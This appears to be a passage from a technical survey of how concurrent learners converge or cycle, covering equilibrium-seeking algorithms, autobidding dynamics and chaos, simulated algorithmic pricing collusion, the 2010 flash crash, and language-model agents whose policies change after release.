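Learners can reach an equilibrium in symmetric games, where swapping two agents' policies swaps their returns, even if only dissatisfied agents change policy. In these games, agents with the same policy are either all satisfied or all dissatisfied. Consider the largest group of agents that share a policy. If anyone outside it is dissatisfied, that agent can copy the group. If everyone outside is satisfied but the group is not, its members can all copy an outsider. The largest group grows each time, until all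 agents are satisfied or everyone shares one policy. If that shared policy leaves them dissatisfied, they can all switch to an equilibrium together.

Independent learners are not given this route, so they have to find one like it by random search. In the algorithm for symmetric Markov games, each agent chooses from a finite grid of policies and holds its choice fixed while it estimates how much it could gain by switching. If the estimated gain is large enough, the agent sometimes picks a new policy at random. If all agents run the algorithm, they reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability. Yongacoglu and colleagues also prove that suitable routes exist in every two-player game, but their learning guarantee covers only symmetric games. Like the earlier random-search methods, the algorithm can be slow when agents must find a rare joint policy by chance.

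### No-regret learning

No-regret rules, such as multiplicative weights with suitable step sizes, limit an agent's regret whatever the other agents do. If every agent in a repeated matrix game follows such a rule, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but the agents' current policies may never settle.

Regret compares an agent's payoff with that of the best fixed action, but it doesn't account for how the others would have responded to that action. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no regret, because defection was the better reply to every move its opponent made. After the first round it earns 1 per round, although it could have earned 3 by always cooperating.

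### Opponent shaping

An agent that uses opponent shaping predicts how its own policy will change what the others learn. Suppose the row player in matching pennies expects the column player to take a gradient step of size 0.05. That step would change y by −0.2x, so the row player maximises 4x(y − 0.2x) instead of 4xy. Its gradient is then 4y − 1.6x, and the −1.6x term pulls it back towards the even mixture. If both players look ahead in this way, they spiral in to the equilibrium.

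The prediction can also be wrong. Suppose the column player's policy is frozen at 60% heads, so y is 0.1. The row player could earn 0.2 per round by always showing heads, but it settles at 75% heads and earns only 0.1 because it predicts a response that the column player never makes.

In general-sum games, opponent shaping can change which outcome the agents reach. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a well-known version called learning with opponent-learning awareness. In their experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of these agents often learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. There is no general proof that opponent-shaping agents converge, and each agent needs a good model of how the others learn.

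### Approximating a potential

Two methods from 2026 are meant to bring the stability of potential games to games without an exact potential. The first, near-potential policy optimisation, searches for a shared function that works only near the joint policy it recommends. *NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) starts with a guess at this function and trains all agents to maximise it together. It then trains each agent separately to maximise its own reward against the others' policies. If an agent can gain by deviating, the algorithm adjusts the shared function and repeats the process.

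A small game shows why the choice of function matters.

| | Column plays B1 | Column plays B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A1** | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| **Row plays A2** | 0.5, 1.75 | 0, 2 |

The only equilibrium is A1 and B1. Agents trained to maximise their total reward choose A2 and B1, which gives a total of 2.25, but the row player could then gain 0.5 by switching. Kalanther and colleagues let the algorithm choose the weight on each player's reward. It gave the row player's reward a weight of about 0.75, so that A1 and B1 maximise the shared function.

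They then tested six games ranging from this one to matching pennies. With the new method, no player could gain more than 0.052 by deviating. Independent learners using proximal policy optimisation, a popular policy gradient method, cycled instead of converging in three of the six games. The shared function in this experiment had a single peak at one joint policy, so the algorithm was in effect moving the peak until players had little to gain by deviating from it.

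In a larger simulation with six agents, in which some collect food and others chase them, the new method reduced the largest gain from deviating to 11.1, compared with 23.9 for the independent learners and 51.8 for agents trained on their total reward. These figures are estimates because the deviations were found by training, and better ones may exist. Kalanther and colleagues prove that a good shared function yields an approximate equilibrium, but not that the training finds one.

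The other method, metric-gradient projection, changes the direction of learning. Zhang and colleagues collect the agents' proposed updates at many recent joint policies and find the single function whose gradient fits them best. The agents follow that gradient and discard the rest of the update. In the earlier game where the players' gradients are y − x and −x − y, if the sampled policies are spread evenly in all directions, the projection keeps −x and −y and removes the rotation.

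In matching pennies, the same procedure would remove the entire update, and the players would stop wherever they were. The bound on how far the agents end up from equilibrium accounts for this with a term proportional to the discarded part, so the method guarantees an outcome near equilibrium only when that part is small.

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions on ten scenarios from Melting Pot, a set of simulated social situations, with five runs of each. Both versions averaged about 98% on a normalised measure of reward, compared with 78% for the method they were built on and 48% for independent learners. Higher rewards do not necessarily mean that the agents were closer to equilibrium. The paper compares cyclic energy on three scenarios, where it averaged 0.07 for one version and 411 for the other, although both earned high rewards. If the two figures are on the same scale, removing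 cycles can't fully explain the improvement in reward.

### What the other agents must do

| Method | Where it settles | What settles | What the other agents must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent policy gradient** | Markov potential games | Current policies, near an equilibrium | Run policy gradient with small steps |
| **Best response with inertia** | Weakly acyclic games, including connected ones | Current actions, at a pure equilibrium | Follow the same rule |
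| **Win or learn fast** | Repeated games with two players and two actions | Current policies | Follow the same rule |
| **Fast and slow players** | Two-player zero-sum games | The slow player's policy, in the example above | Learn at the agreed speed |
| **Q-learning with constant steps and inertia** | Weakly acyclic Markov games | Current policies, with high probability | Run the same algorithm, but on any schedule |
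| **Optimistic updates** | Two-player zero-sum games | Current policies | Make the same correction |
| **Regularisation** | Two-player zero-sum games | Current policies, possibly away from the equilibrium | Use a penalty too |
| **Satisficing with random search** | Symmetric Markov games | Current policies, near an equilibrium with high probability | Run the same algorithm |
| **No-regret learning** | Repeated matrix games | The record of joint play | Nothing for the agent's own guarantee; have low regret for the joint result |
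| **Opponent shaping** | No general guarantee | Current policies in some games | Learn as the agent predicts |
| **Near-potential policy optimisation** | No guarantee for training | Joint policy from which agents gain little by deviating, in tests | Train under one program |
| **Metric-gradient projection** | Games with a small cyclic part | Policies near a resting point | Let one program combine all updates |

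Most of these guarantees require every agent to follow the prescribed rule, but a company that deploys agents controls only its own. It can use any of these methods while it trains its agents together in a simulator. After release, those guarantees no longer apply if its agents keep learning alongside competitors' agents that follow other rules.

One agent can sometimes stabilise the system on its own. Suppose the column player in matching pennies uses ordinary gradient learning with very small steps. If the row player alone uses "win or learn fast" and doubles its steps when losing, the distance from the equilibrium halves with each cycle around it. A penalty on the row player alone also makes both players settle. Optimism is less effective, because when only the row player is optimistic and both use a step size of 0.05, the squared distance still grows by about 0.2% per step. These calculations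 apply to one game and one kind of opponent, so a company cannot assume that the same remedy will work against a competitor whose learning rule is unknown.

Two weaker guarantees require less of the other agents, but neither makes those agents settle. A no-regret agent limits its own regret against any opponent. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that an agent using fictitious play eventually does as well as a best response if its opponent's policy settles.

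A single company also cannot control the structure of the game, because it depends on everyone's payoffs. Suppose a driver who wants to avoid traffic shares two identical routes with an advertising van that is paid to travel alongside the driver. The driver gains by choosing a different route from the van, and the van gains by choosing the same one, so their best responses cycle as in matching pennies. If the van were replaced by a second driver who also wanted to avoid traffic, this would be a potential game. A new entrant with different goals can therefore invalidate a guarantee even if every existing agent keeps its rule and its rewards.

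Someone who controls all the agents, or who can set conditions for joining the system, is better placed to make the agents settle. A warehouse operator can run one algorithm on every robot, and an exchange could limit how often trading programs update. Both would still need to check which outcome the agents reach. Johnston and colleagues point out that in a connected game, whoever decides the order in which players best respond can steer them from any joint action that is not an equilibrium to any pure equilibrium, including the one the controller prefers.

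### Stable outcomes that serve the agents or others badly

The four drivers settle on the narrow route, where their trips total 160 minutes. If two of them took the wide route, the total would be 130. They don't stay at that split because a driver on the wide route can cut its trip from 45 minutes to 30 by switching, which adds 10 minutes to the trip of each of the two drivers already on the narrow route. If the drivers took turns on the wide route, two at a time, each would average 32.5 minutes a day instead of 40. Learning lowers the potential at every step, but the last two switches increase the total travel time.

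There can also be several outcomes the agents could settle on, some much better than others. Leonardos and colleagues note that different equilibria of a Markov potential game can give the same agent different returns, and their theorem does not establish which one the learners will reach. Agents may also settle on an outcome that suits all of them but harms outsiders, as when sellers' pricing programs keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

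## Evidence from automated bidding and pricing

Companies already compete using adaptive programs that adjust bids in advertising auctions and prices in online shops. Most evidence on how these programs affect each other comes from theorems and simulations, because companies rarely disclose how their software works.

### How an autobidder adjusts its bids

An advertiser that uses an autobidder sets a goal, such as winning as many sales as possible for at most $2 of advertising per sale, and the program bids on each item for it. This kind of goal is called a return-on-spend target. At $2 per sale, a click with a 10% chance of leading to a sale is worth $0.20, and the advertiser meets its target if the clicks it wins are together worth at least what it pays for them.

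Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, study programs that bid each item's value times a single multiplier, m. The program's slack, U, is the value it wins minus what it pays. The update rule in continuous time is

dm/dt = U(m)

so the program raises its bids when it has slack and lowers them when it is overspending. The paper notes that advertising systems use controllers of this kind in practice.

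The auctions are second-price, meaning the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A profit-maximizing bidder would use a multiplier of 1, but an autobidder maximizes value within the limit set by its target. In one of the paper's examples, an autobidder with a multiplier of 1 wins items worth 8 and pays 7. Raising the multiplier to 7/6 adds an item worth 7 at a price of 8. The advertiser then gets items worth 15 and pays 15, which leaves no slack.

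The rule meets the target on average even if the multiplier never settles. The multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack, so its change over any period equals the total slack in that period. If the multiplier stays between 0 and 3, the average shortfall over 1,000 units of time is at most 0.003. An advertiser that checks only its long-run average therefore cannot tell whether the bids have settled.

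### Two bidders settle, but three may not

Suppose two autobidders compete for two items. Each values its favourite item at 2 and the other at 1. While each wins its favourite, it pays the other's bid for that item, so the multipliers change at these rates:

dm₁/dt = 2 − m₂ and dm₂/dt = 2 − m₁

Neither multiplier changes when both are 2. If the bidders start with equal multipliers, they approach this equilibrium. If bidder 1 starts slightly higher, bidder 2's price rises and its multiplier falls, which makes bidder 1's item cheaper and lets bidder 1 bid higher still. The bidders then end up at another equilibrium, where one multiplier is near 2 and the other near 1. The first equilibrium is therefore a saddle, like those in the linear-quadratic games.

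Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders always converge to some equilibrium if their multipliers stay bounded and no single item matters much. When a bidder's multiplier is above 1, each extra item it wins costs more than it is worth, so raising the multiplier reduces the bidder's own slack. Any patch of starting points therefore shrinks in area as it moves. This rules out closed loops, because paths cannot cross a loop and the area inside it would have to stay the same. In two dimensions, a bounded path must converge to an equilibrium if there are no closed loops.

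The argument fails with three bidders. In the paper's example, each bidder again values one item at 2 and another at 1, but bidder 1 sets the price for bidder 2, bidder 2 for bidder 3, and bidder 3 for bidder 1. When bidder 1 bids more, bidder 2 must bid less, so bidder 3 can bid more, and bidder 1 must then bid less. When the multipliers are all near 2, these reactions make them spiral away from that point. In simulations with values drawn from smooth distributions, the multipliers approached the same limit cycle from three random starting points.

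A larger ring of bidders seems to cycle if their number is odd and settle if it is even. A high multiplier forces the next one down, which lets the one after that rise. In simulations, the multipliers settled into this alternating pattern in a ring of four but cycled in a ring of five, where the pattern cannot fit. When Paes Leme and colleagues linked three rings of three, the nine multipliers moved quasi-periodically. Such motion combines rhythms whose periods have an irrational ratio, so it never exactly repeats, although it remains fairly predictable.

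Whether the multipliers settle also depends on the auction's payment rule. In one simulated market, the winner paid a mixture of its own bid and the second-highest. The multipliers kept moving when the winner's own bid made up less than about 15% of the price and converged when it made up more. The paper proves that in pure first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, every multiplier converges to 1 in any market, again provided that no single item matters much. A bidder's slack is then (1 − m) times the value it wins, so the others' bids cannot change its sign. But using one multiplier for all items may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction, and advertisers that switch to a different strategy would lose the guarantee of convergence.

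### Chaos in bidding

Finding quasi-periodic motion did not show whether autobidders could also be chaotic, in the sense defined earlier. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) tackles this question by making autobidders imitate Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit that is already known to be chaotic and is described by three changing quantities.

The main difficulty is that autobidders usually push each other's multipliers down, because a higher bid by one raises the price for another, whereas some quantities in the circuit push each other up. Adding a mirror bidder for each quantity solves this. The mirror's multiplier stays close to 3 − m, where m is the original bidder's multiplier. When m rises, the mirror's multiplier falls, which lowers a third bidder's price and lets that bidder's multiplier rise. Many items with carefully chosen minimum prices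 then reproduce the circuit's curved response.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a market built this way can match the circuit's rates of change as closely as desired. Two systems with almost the same rates of change can still follow different paths, so this alone does not prove that the market is chaotic. The evidence for chaos is numerical. The largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.142, so the forecaster in the earlier example could predict the multipliers for about 81 units of time. They also checked a geometric condition associated with chaos, but without the rigorous computer arithmetic used in an earlier proof for the circuit.

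The construction is elaborate, and nothing suggests that a real advertising market has this structure. It matters because the chaos occurs in continuous time, so smaller steps would not remove it.

The second main result uses a much simpler market, the one with two bidders and two items described above, but with updates in discrete steps. If both bidders start with the same multiplier, each step changes it to

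m × e^(η(2 − m))

where η is the learning rate. The outcome depends on how large η is:

| Learning rate η | What happens to the shared multiplier |
|---|---|
| **0.9** | It settles at 2 |
| **1.1** | It alternates between a low and a high value |
| **1.5** | It moves irregularly: from 1 it goes to 4.48, 0.11 and 1.85 |
| **1.61 or more** | The paper proves Li–Yorke chaos |

Anagnostides and colleagues caution that their discrete-time results depend on large learning rates. In this example, the chaos also requires identical starting points. Bidders have no reason to use a multiplier below 1, and if they never do, the chaos disappears and the multiplier alternates between two values. In the continuous-time version, any difference between the bidders grows until one of them holds the high multiplier. The example therefore shows that a very simple market can be chaotic, but not that the chaos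 would persist if real bidders differed slightly.

Another example has only one autobidder, facing fixed minimum prices. With a large enough learning rate, its multiplier follows the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. An engineer who sees erratic bids therefore cannot assume that competing learners are responsible.

### Welfare without convergence

Bidding that never settles can still allocate the items well. In the simple market with identical bidders, each bidder wins its favourite item at every step, even when the multipliers are chaotic. The items always go to the bidders that value them most, for a total value of 4. The auctioneer's average revenue is also 4, the same as at the symmetric equilibrium, although revenue in any one round can be far higher or lower.

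More general guarantees exist for closely related bidding rules. Anagnostides and colleagues cite Gaitonde and colleagues (2023) and Lucier and colleagues (2024), who proved that liquid welfare is at least half of the optimum whether or not the bids converge. Liquid welfare is the total amount that advertisers would be able and willing to pay for what they win.

Half of the optimum is a weak guarantee for a market that never settles, but it would be no stronger if the market converged. Suppose two bidders each have a different favourite item, which they value at 10, and value the other item at 1. The best allocation is worth 20. At one equilibrium, a single bidder wins both items, for a total of 11, or 55% of the optimum. As the value of the favourite items rises, this share falls towards 50%.

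Some kinds of instability are still harmful despite the guarantee. When the single autobidder facing minimum prices became chaotic, average welfare and revenue both fell well below their equilibrium values. That example uses a large learning rate and a different update rule, so an auctioneer would need to check that its own bidders meet the assumptions of the welfare theorems before relying on those theorems.

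### Early simulations of price wars

Researchers studied cycles between pricing programs well before autobidding became common. Suppose two sellers offer the same product and most customers buy from the cheaper one. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, until the profit per sale is so small that one of them does better by raising its price and serving the few customers who do not compare prices. The other then raises its price to just below that level, and the undercutting starts again, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle.

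Learning sellers can make such price wars less severe. *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Tesauro and Kephart, 2002) simulated two Q-learning sellers in three model markets. Both sellers converged in all three markets when they gave little weight to future profit, and in some cases they also converged, exactly or approximately, when they gave it more. The Q-learners earned more than sellers that looked no more than a short way ahead, and they reduced or eliminated the price wars. The price cycles in these simulations thus came mainly from short-sighted rules, and learning about longer-term effects reduced them.

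The learners did not always settle completely. Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, found two kinds of outcome with identical sellers. In one, both sellers learned the same policy and their Q-values satisfied the Bellman relation exactly. In the other, the sellers' policies differed and kept changing, while the error in the Bellman relation stayed small but never reached zero. They call the second outcome pseudo-convergence. It has no equivalent in ordinary single-agent Q-learning. An engineer who accepted a small error as proof of convergence would not notice that the policies were still changing.

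### Simulated sellers that settle on high prices

In the best-known pricing experiment, the learners usually settled, but at prices that were bad for customers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers of similar products. In each period, both chose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each seller remembered both prices from the previous period, so there were 225 states and each seller had 3,375 Q-values to learn. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers chose prices at random at first and explored less over time.

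Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 runs of each. They counted a run as converged if neither seller's preferred price changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods, so convergence here refers to the sellers' policies rather than their profits.

Nearly all runs converged. The average time to converge ranged from about 400,000 periods to several million, and was 850,000 with settings in the middle of the tested range. That many periods would take more than 2,300 years if sellers changed prices once a day, or about 19 months if they changed them every minute. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier and that they deliberately chose slow learners.

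The sellers' profits reached 70% to 90%, depending on the settings, on a scale where 0% is the profit in the single-period equilibrium and 100% is the profit they would earn as a monopoly. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but did not disappear.

The policies often settled while the prices did not. The table shows the results for one combination of settings.

| Prices after convergence | Share of runs | Average profit gain | Runs in which both sellers play best responses |
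|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant** | 64% | 86% | 67% |
| **Two-period cycle** | 24% | 85% | 29% |
| **Longer cycle** | 12% | 79% | 2.5% |

In all these runs, each seller's policy has stopped changing. A policy gives a price for every pair of previous prices, so two fixed policies can still produce a cycle of prices, just as tit-for-tat can produce changing actions. Calvano and colleagues suggest that some of the two-period cycles approximate a price that was not among the 15 options. A regulator who saw only these prices could wrongly conclude that the sellers were still learning.

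Convergence in this experiment also depends on exploration fading over time. After 850,000 periods with mid-range settings, a seller chooses randomly about once every 4,900 periods, and the rate keeps falling. Calvano and colleagues report that runs converge only when exploration has almost ended. The result does not cover sellers that keep exploring, which a company would have reason to do if it expected demand to change.

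*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) finds that learners whose exploration does not fade can cycle in traffic games. Its analysis suggests that the same would happen in pricing, but the paper leaves that question open. It also proposes treating cycles with high average prices as evidence that the designers colluded on their learning settings. But the fixed policies in the table can also produce cycles with high profits, so a regulator would need evidence beyond the prices to infer collusion.

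### Collusion or incomplete learning

Economists disagree about why the simulated prices are high. Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if the sellers also reward one another for keeping prices high and punish one another for cutting them. Without being programmed to do so, the two sellers in their simulations respond to a price cut by one of them with a temporary price war, then gradually return to their earlier prices.

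Two further tests support this explanation. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than competitive profits. Punishment also deters sellers less when they give little weight to future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, of which up to 12 percentage points could result from having only 15 prices to choose from.

Other researchers find that prices can stay high because sellers have not learned enough. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, high prices persist among Q-learners with limited exploration. In this model, firms keep their prices high because they never learn how much they could gain by undercutting their rivals. The theorem covers any number of firms and any finite list of prices, and gives a lower bound on the probability that high prices emerge.

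If prices are high because sellers have not tried undercutting enough, sellers that explore more should eventually find that it is profitable and bring prices down. If prices are high because each seller has learned that undercutting leads to a price war, further learning may confirm that a high price is best. The experiment by Calvano and colleagues is closer to the second case, as around half the runs ended with both sellers playing best responses.

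*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) examines how high prices can break down when sellers have no memory. Suppose one seller undercuts the other and takes all the customers. The undercut seller's Q-value for its current price then falls with every sale it misses. If that seller gives no weight to the future and uses a step size of 0.1, a Q-value of 5 falls to 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65. If its second-best price has a Q-value of 4, it switches after three losses. When it undercuts in turn, the other seller starts losing customers, and prices follow something like an Edgeworth cycle.

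According to the paper, such a cycle in prices does not imply a cycle in Q-values. The sellers may repeat the same sequence of prices while their Q-values drift, and under stated conditions this drift eventually breaks the cycle. Q-values can therefore show that learning is progressing when the prices do not. In the runs with settled policies, by contrast, prices moved even though learning had stopped.

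*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) randomises which sellers face each other to test whether repeatedly meeting the same rival affects prices. Prices are higher when learners keep the same partner. This is consistent with the sellers adapting to each other, but the paper states that its tests do not establish that cause. The effect remains when the learners cannot observe anything that would let them punish a rival, so punishment is an unlikely explanation in those cases.

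### When learners reach a competitive outcome

Simulations can show what learners do in particular markets, but not which features of a market determine the outcome. Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, derives general conditions for a class of actor-critic learners. These learners estimate the value of each action and shift their policies towards those with the highest estimates, in steps that shrink over time.

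He proves that, after enough learning, the policies approximately follow a differential equation. The learners reach each stable resting point of this equation with positive probability and never settle at an unstable one. One can therefore calculate the eigenvalues at an equilibrium to find out whether it can be learned, as in the linear-quadratic games.

In his main example, two firms compete by choosing quantities rather than prices. Suppose the market price is 1 − q₁ − q₂ and production costs nothing. If firm 2 produces one unit more, firm 1's best response is to produce half a unit less. If both firms gradually move towards their best responses, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are −0.5 and −1.5. Both are negative, so the firms return to the competitive equilibrium after a small deviation.

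This can change if the firms' policies depend on a signal of past behaviour. Suppose the signal has two values, and the firms' quantities affect which value comes next. At the competitive equilibrium, both firms ignore the signal. If firm 2 starts producing slightly less under one value, that value becomes more profitable for firm 1, which adjusts its quantities to make that value more likely. When the signal is sensitive enough to quantities, firm 1's adjustment can be larger than the change that caused it, and the firms move away from the competitive equilibrium.

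Possnig proves that for some signals the firms never learn the competitive equilibrium, even though it would be stable if they ignored the signal. Under further conditions, they have a positive probability of learning a collusive equilibrium, in which they produce little when the signal takes one value and punish each other with high output when it takes the other. If the signal is just the last price, stability depends only on the firms' payoffs, and they can learn the competitive equilibrium. The information a company gives its pricing program can therefore matter as much as the learning rule.

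The learners may also reach neither outcome. Possnig notes in *Deep Learning to Collude* that, in the long run, such learners can approach limit cycles as well as resting points. These theorems apply to step sizes that shrink to zero, so they describe programs that gradually stop adapting rather than ones that keep responding to new data at the same speed.

Simulations with sellers who take turns give similarly mixed results. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, found that Q-learners can converge to collusive equilibria. As the number of possible prices increased, the learners more often ended in asymmetric cycles with prices above the competitive level. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* extends this model to sellers whose costs vary at random. With moderate cost uncertainty, the sellers coordinated on a constant price or an Edgeworth cycle, but with greater uncertainty,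 only price wars remained.

Differences between the learners also affect the outcome. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the Q-learner with the higher learning rate tended to charge less and earn more than its rival, especially when the rates were as far apart as 0.5 and 0.01. This comparison does not show that a seller would earn more by raising its own rate. But if companies believe it would, competition could push them towards fast learning, and many of the convergence results require slow learning. Mixing different kinds of seller can also prevent a stable high price, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found when a language model competed with a Q-learner.

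### What field data can establish

No study described above documents real bidding or pricing software that cycles because it learns. The autobidding papers assume that each program knows the value of every item and that nothing in the market changes except the bids. In real markets, advertisers enter and leave and demand changes throughout the day, so bids would move even if every program stopped learning.

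The field evidence on pricing covers how common the software is and how high prices are. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Possnig cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by 28% after enough stations had adopted pricing algorithms. This rise is consistent with the high prices in the simulations, but margins alone do not show whether the programs were learning, whether their policies had settled, or whether they were punishing each other for price cuts.

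Data on price cycles would not be enough either, because the same cycle could come from learners that are still adapting, fixed policies that react to each other, or a simple rule to undercut the cheapest rival. To tell these apart, an investigator would need records of the programs' policies at different times, or at least of how each program responded to the same situation months apart.

### The 2010 flash crash

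People often cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010 as an example of what interacting algorithms can do. Major US share indices, which had already fallen that day, dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Later that year, a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators traced much of the fall to an automated order to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts.

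The selling program's target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume without adding lasting demand. If volume doubled to 20,000 contracts, the selling program would try to sell 1,800, even as the price fell. An automatic five-second pause in trading of the futures contract then interrupted this feedback, and the price began to recover.

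The regulators' explanation of the crash does not require any program to learn, although some may have been adapting. The selling program followed the same rule throughout, and its sales changed only because the trading volume did. The crash is therefore evidence that fixed trading rules can amplify each other's effects, and a company could face the same danger even if it freezes its policies.

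## Language-model agents that adapt after release

Most language models do not learn after release, which seems a strong reason to doubt that this theory applies to them. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers usually freeze these before release. If no model's weights change, concurrent learning seems to end at release.

A language-model agent's policy can change even when its weights are frozen. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy by the weights and the harness, which is the system prompt, stored memories, skill files and control code around the model. An edit to any of these can change what the agent does in the same situation. Developers can also update the weights during use or replace the whole model.

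| Channel | What changes | How fast | Does the theory of gradient or value learning apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | The text of the current interaction | With every message | Not directly, because nobody knows which update rule the model follows |
| **Memories and skills** | Stored text and code | After a task or a batch of tasks | Not directly, because a single edit can be very large |
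| **Live training** | The weights | Every two hours or less in one product | Yes, with the usual gaps for neural networks |
| **Replacement** | The whole model | Every few months | Only as an analogy |

### Context within one interaction

A model's context is the text it receives before it produces its next output. In a repeated game, the context includes past moves, so the model's choices can change from round to round while its weights stay the same. Such an agent follows a fixed rule that turns histories into actions, as tit-for-tat does. Fictitious play is also a fixed rule, and in Shapley's game it cycles forever. A model with fixed weights could do the same if it responds to its history in a similar way.

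*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes a network of language-model agents mathematically. In each round, one agent chosen at random writes a new response based on its neighbours' latest responses, while every agent's initial prompt stays fixed. Each agent's output therefore depends on what the others have written, even though no agent's weights change.

The convergence theorems for gradient and value learners do not apply to a model that adapts by reading its context, because it has no known step size or table of values. Its adaptation also ends when the interaction does, unless something stores the text. Adaptation can also be slow. In an experiment in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), one player's strategy changed midway through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the language models detected the change but adapted more slowly than human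 players.

### Stored memories and skills

Memory lets an agent carry what it learns in one interaction into the next. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In one game, a player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. Agents played each game five or ten times with frozen weights. GPT-6 Astra's normalised score rose by 23.8 points between the first few attempts and the last few, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose by 23.0. Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points when its prompt included full records of earlier attempts, but only 0.3 without them.

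These agents changed their policies substantially within ten attempts, but each game's underlying rules were fixed and no other agent was learning. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when the task changes. They first gave 50 user requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Many lacked necessary details, so the agent had to learn to ask for them. The next 50 requests contained all the necessary details, and the researchers penalised needless questions.

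One method, GEPA, rewrites a section of the system prompt in response to feedback. In separate tests on incomplete requests, the untrained agent asked for clarification about 5% of the time. The rate rose to 29.8% after the first 50 tasks, then fell to 11.2% after the next 50. The gain in accuracy also fell, from 15.5 percentage points to 2.5. In a longer sequence of tasks, another method accepted an edit that overwrote the instructions in three files, and the rate of clarifying questions fell from 60.8% to 8.5%.

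A gradient learner taking small steps could not reverse its policy in one update. The closest theory covers rules that jump between policies, such as best response with inertia, but the convergence proofs for these rules require the other agents to follow the same rule. In this experiment, the researchers changed the tasks on a fixed schedule. A competitor that switched strategies could cause similar reversals, and if it switched in response to the agent's edits, the two could cycle as in matching pennies.

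### Weight updates from live use

Some developers keep updating a product's weights after release. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developer uses policy gradient to increase the reward from each suggestion. This method needs data from the current policy, so the developer releases a new version, collects users' responses and updates the weights again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The developer reported in 2025 that the system made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

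Lyft uses value learning, though not in a language model. Since 2021, the company has used live outcomes to update its estimates of the value of matching particular drivers and riders. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches available later. Behdin and colleagues report that the system raised annual revenue by more than $30 million.

The theory applies more directly to these products because their learning rules are known. But neither is a documented case of two learning programs competing with each other. A programmer may adapt to Cursor Tab's suggestions, but their interests are not opposed as the players' are in matching pennies. The risk of cycling would be greater if, for example, two ride-hailing companies kept retraining programs that competed for the same drivers.

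### Replacement by developers

Behdin and colleagues note that most providers of large language models train on static datasets and release new models every few months. A developer whose agents lose to a rival's can change the next version, and the rival can then respond. Each model is fixed between releases, but the joint policy changes with each release, much as it does when players of matching pennies take turns switching between heads and tails.

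This is only an analogy, because developers can also change an agent's goals, tools and training data between releases rather than follow a fixed learning rule. But it shows why the speed of adaptation matters. With the step size of 0.05 used earlier, gradient learners in matching pennies need about 32 updates to circle the equilibrium once. That would take under three days with an update every two hours, but about eight years with quarterly releases, and few observers would recognise such a slow pattern as a cycle.

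### The argument for learning without end

Behdin and colleagues argue that many more deployed systems should learn continually. They criticise the usual practice of training a policy, freezing it and retraining it only after performance has declined. They say that when a reward signal remains available after release and an agent lacks the resources to find an optimal policy, an agent that stops learning performs worse than it could if it kept learning from the signal.

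They give four reasons why a deployed agent's problem keeps changing:

- The agent's own actions change its environment, as when recommendations alter what users like.
- The environment changes for other reasons, such as the seasons or worn machinery.
- The people responsible for the agent change its goals.
- Situations arise that training did not cover.

As evidence, the paper cites an experiment in which the environment switched between sets of rules, and a Q-learner with a constant step size consistently did better than one that converged. The paper acknowledges that some systems can stop learning, such as a checkers program that already plays perfectly.

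They also respond to the objection that frozen policies are safer because developers can test them thoroughly before release. They argue that a frozen policy becomes less safe as the world changes unless people step in, which carries its own risks. That is a good reason not to leave a policy frozen forever, but it does not remove the advantage of testing. A tester can return to a frozen policy and reproduce its failure, whereas a system on a two-hour cycle may have a different policy by the time the test ends. Behdin and colleagues therefore recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy.

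### What happens if many companies take this advice

The argument in *Position* is about one agent in a changing world. If competing companies all act on it, each company's updates add to the changes the others must track. A company might then need to keep learning even if its customers, costs and goals stayed the same. Unlike seasonal change, this change would stop if all the companies stopped learning.

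However, no company can safely be the only one to stop learning, because a rival that keeps learning can find the best response to the policy that company has frozen. The companies could all freeze their policies at an equilibrium, but no company can make its rivals do so, and a company may not know what the equilibrium is. Each company therefore has a reason to keep learning, even if they would all prefer a stable market.

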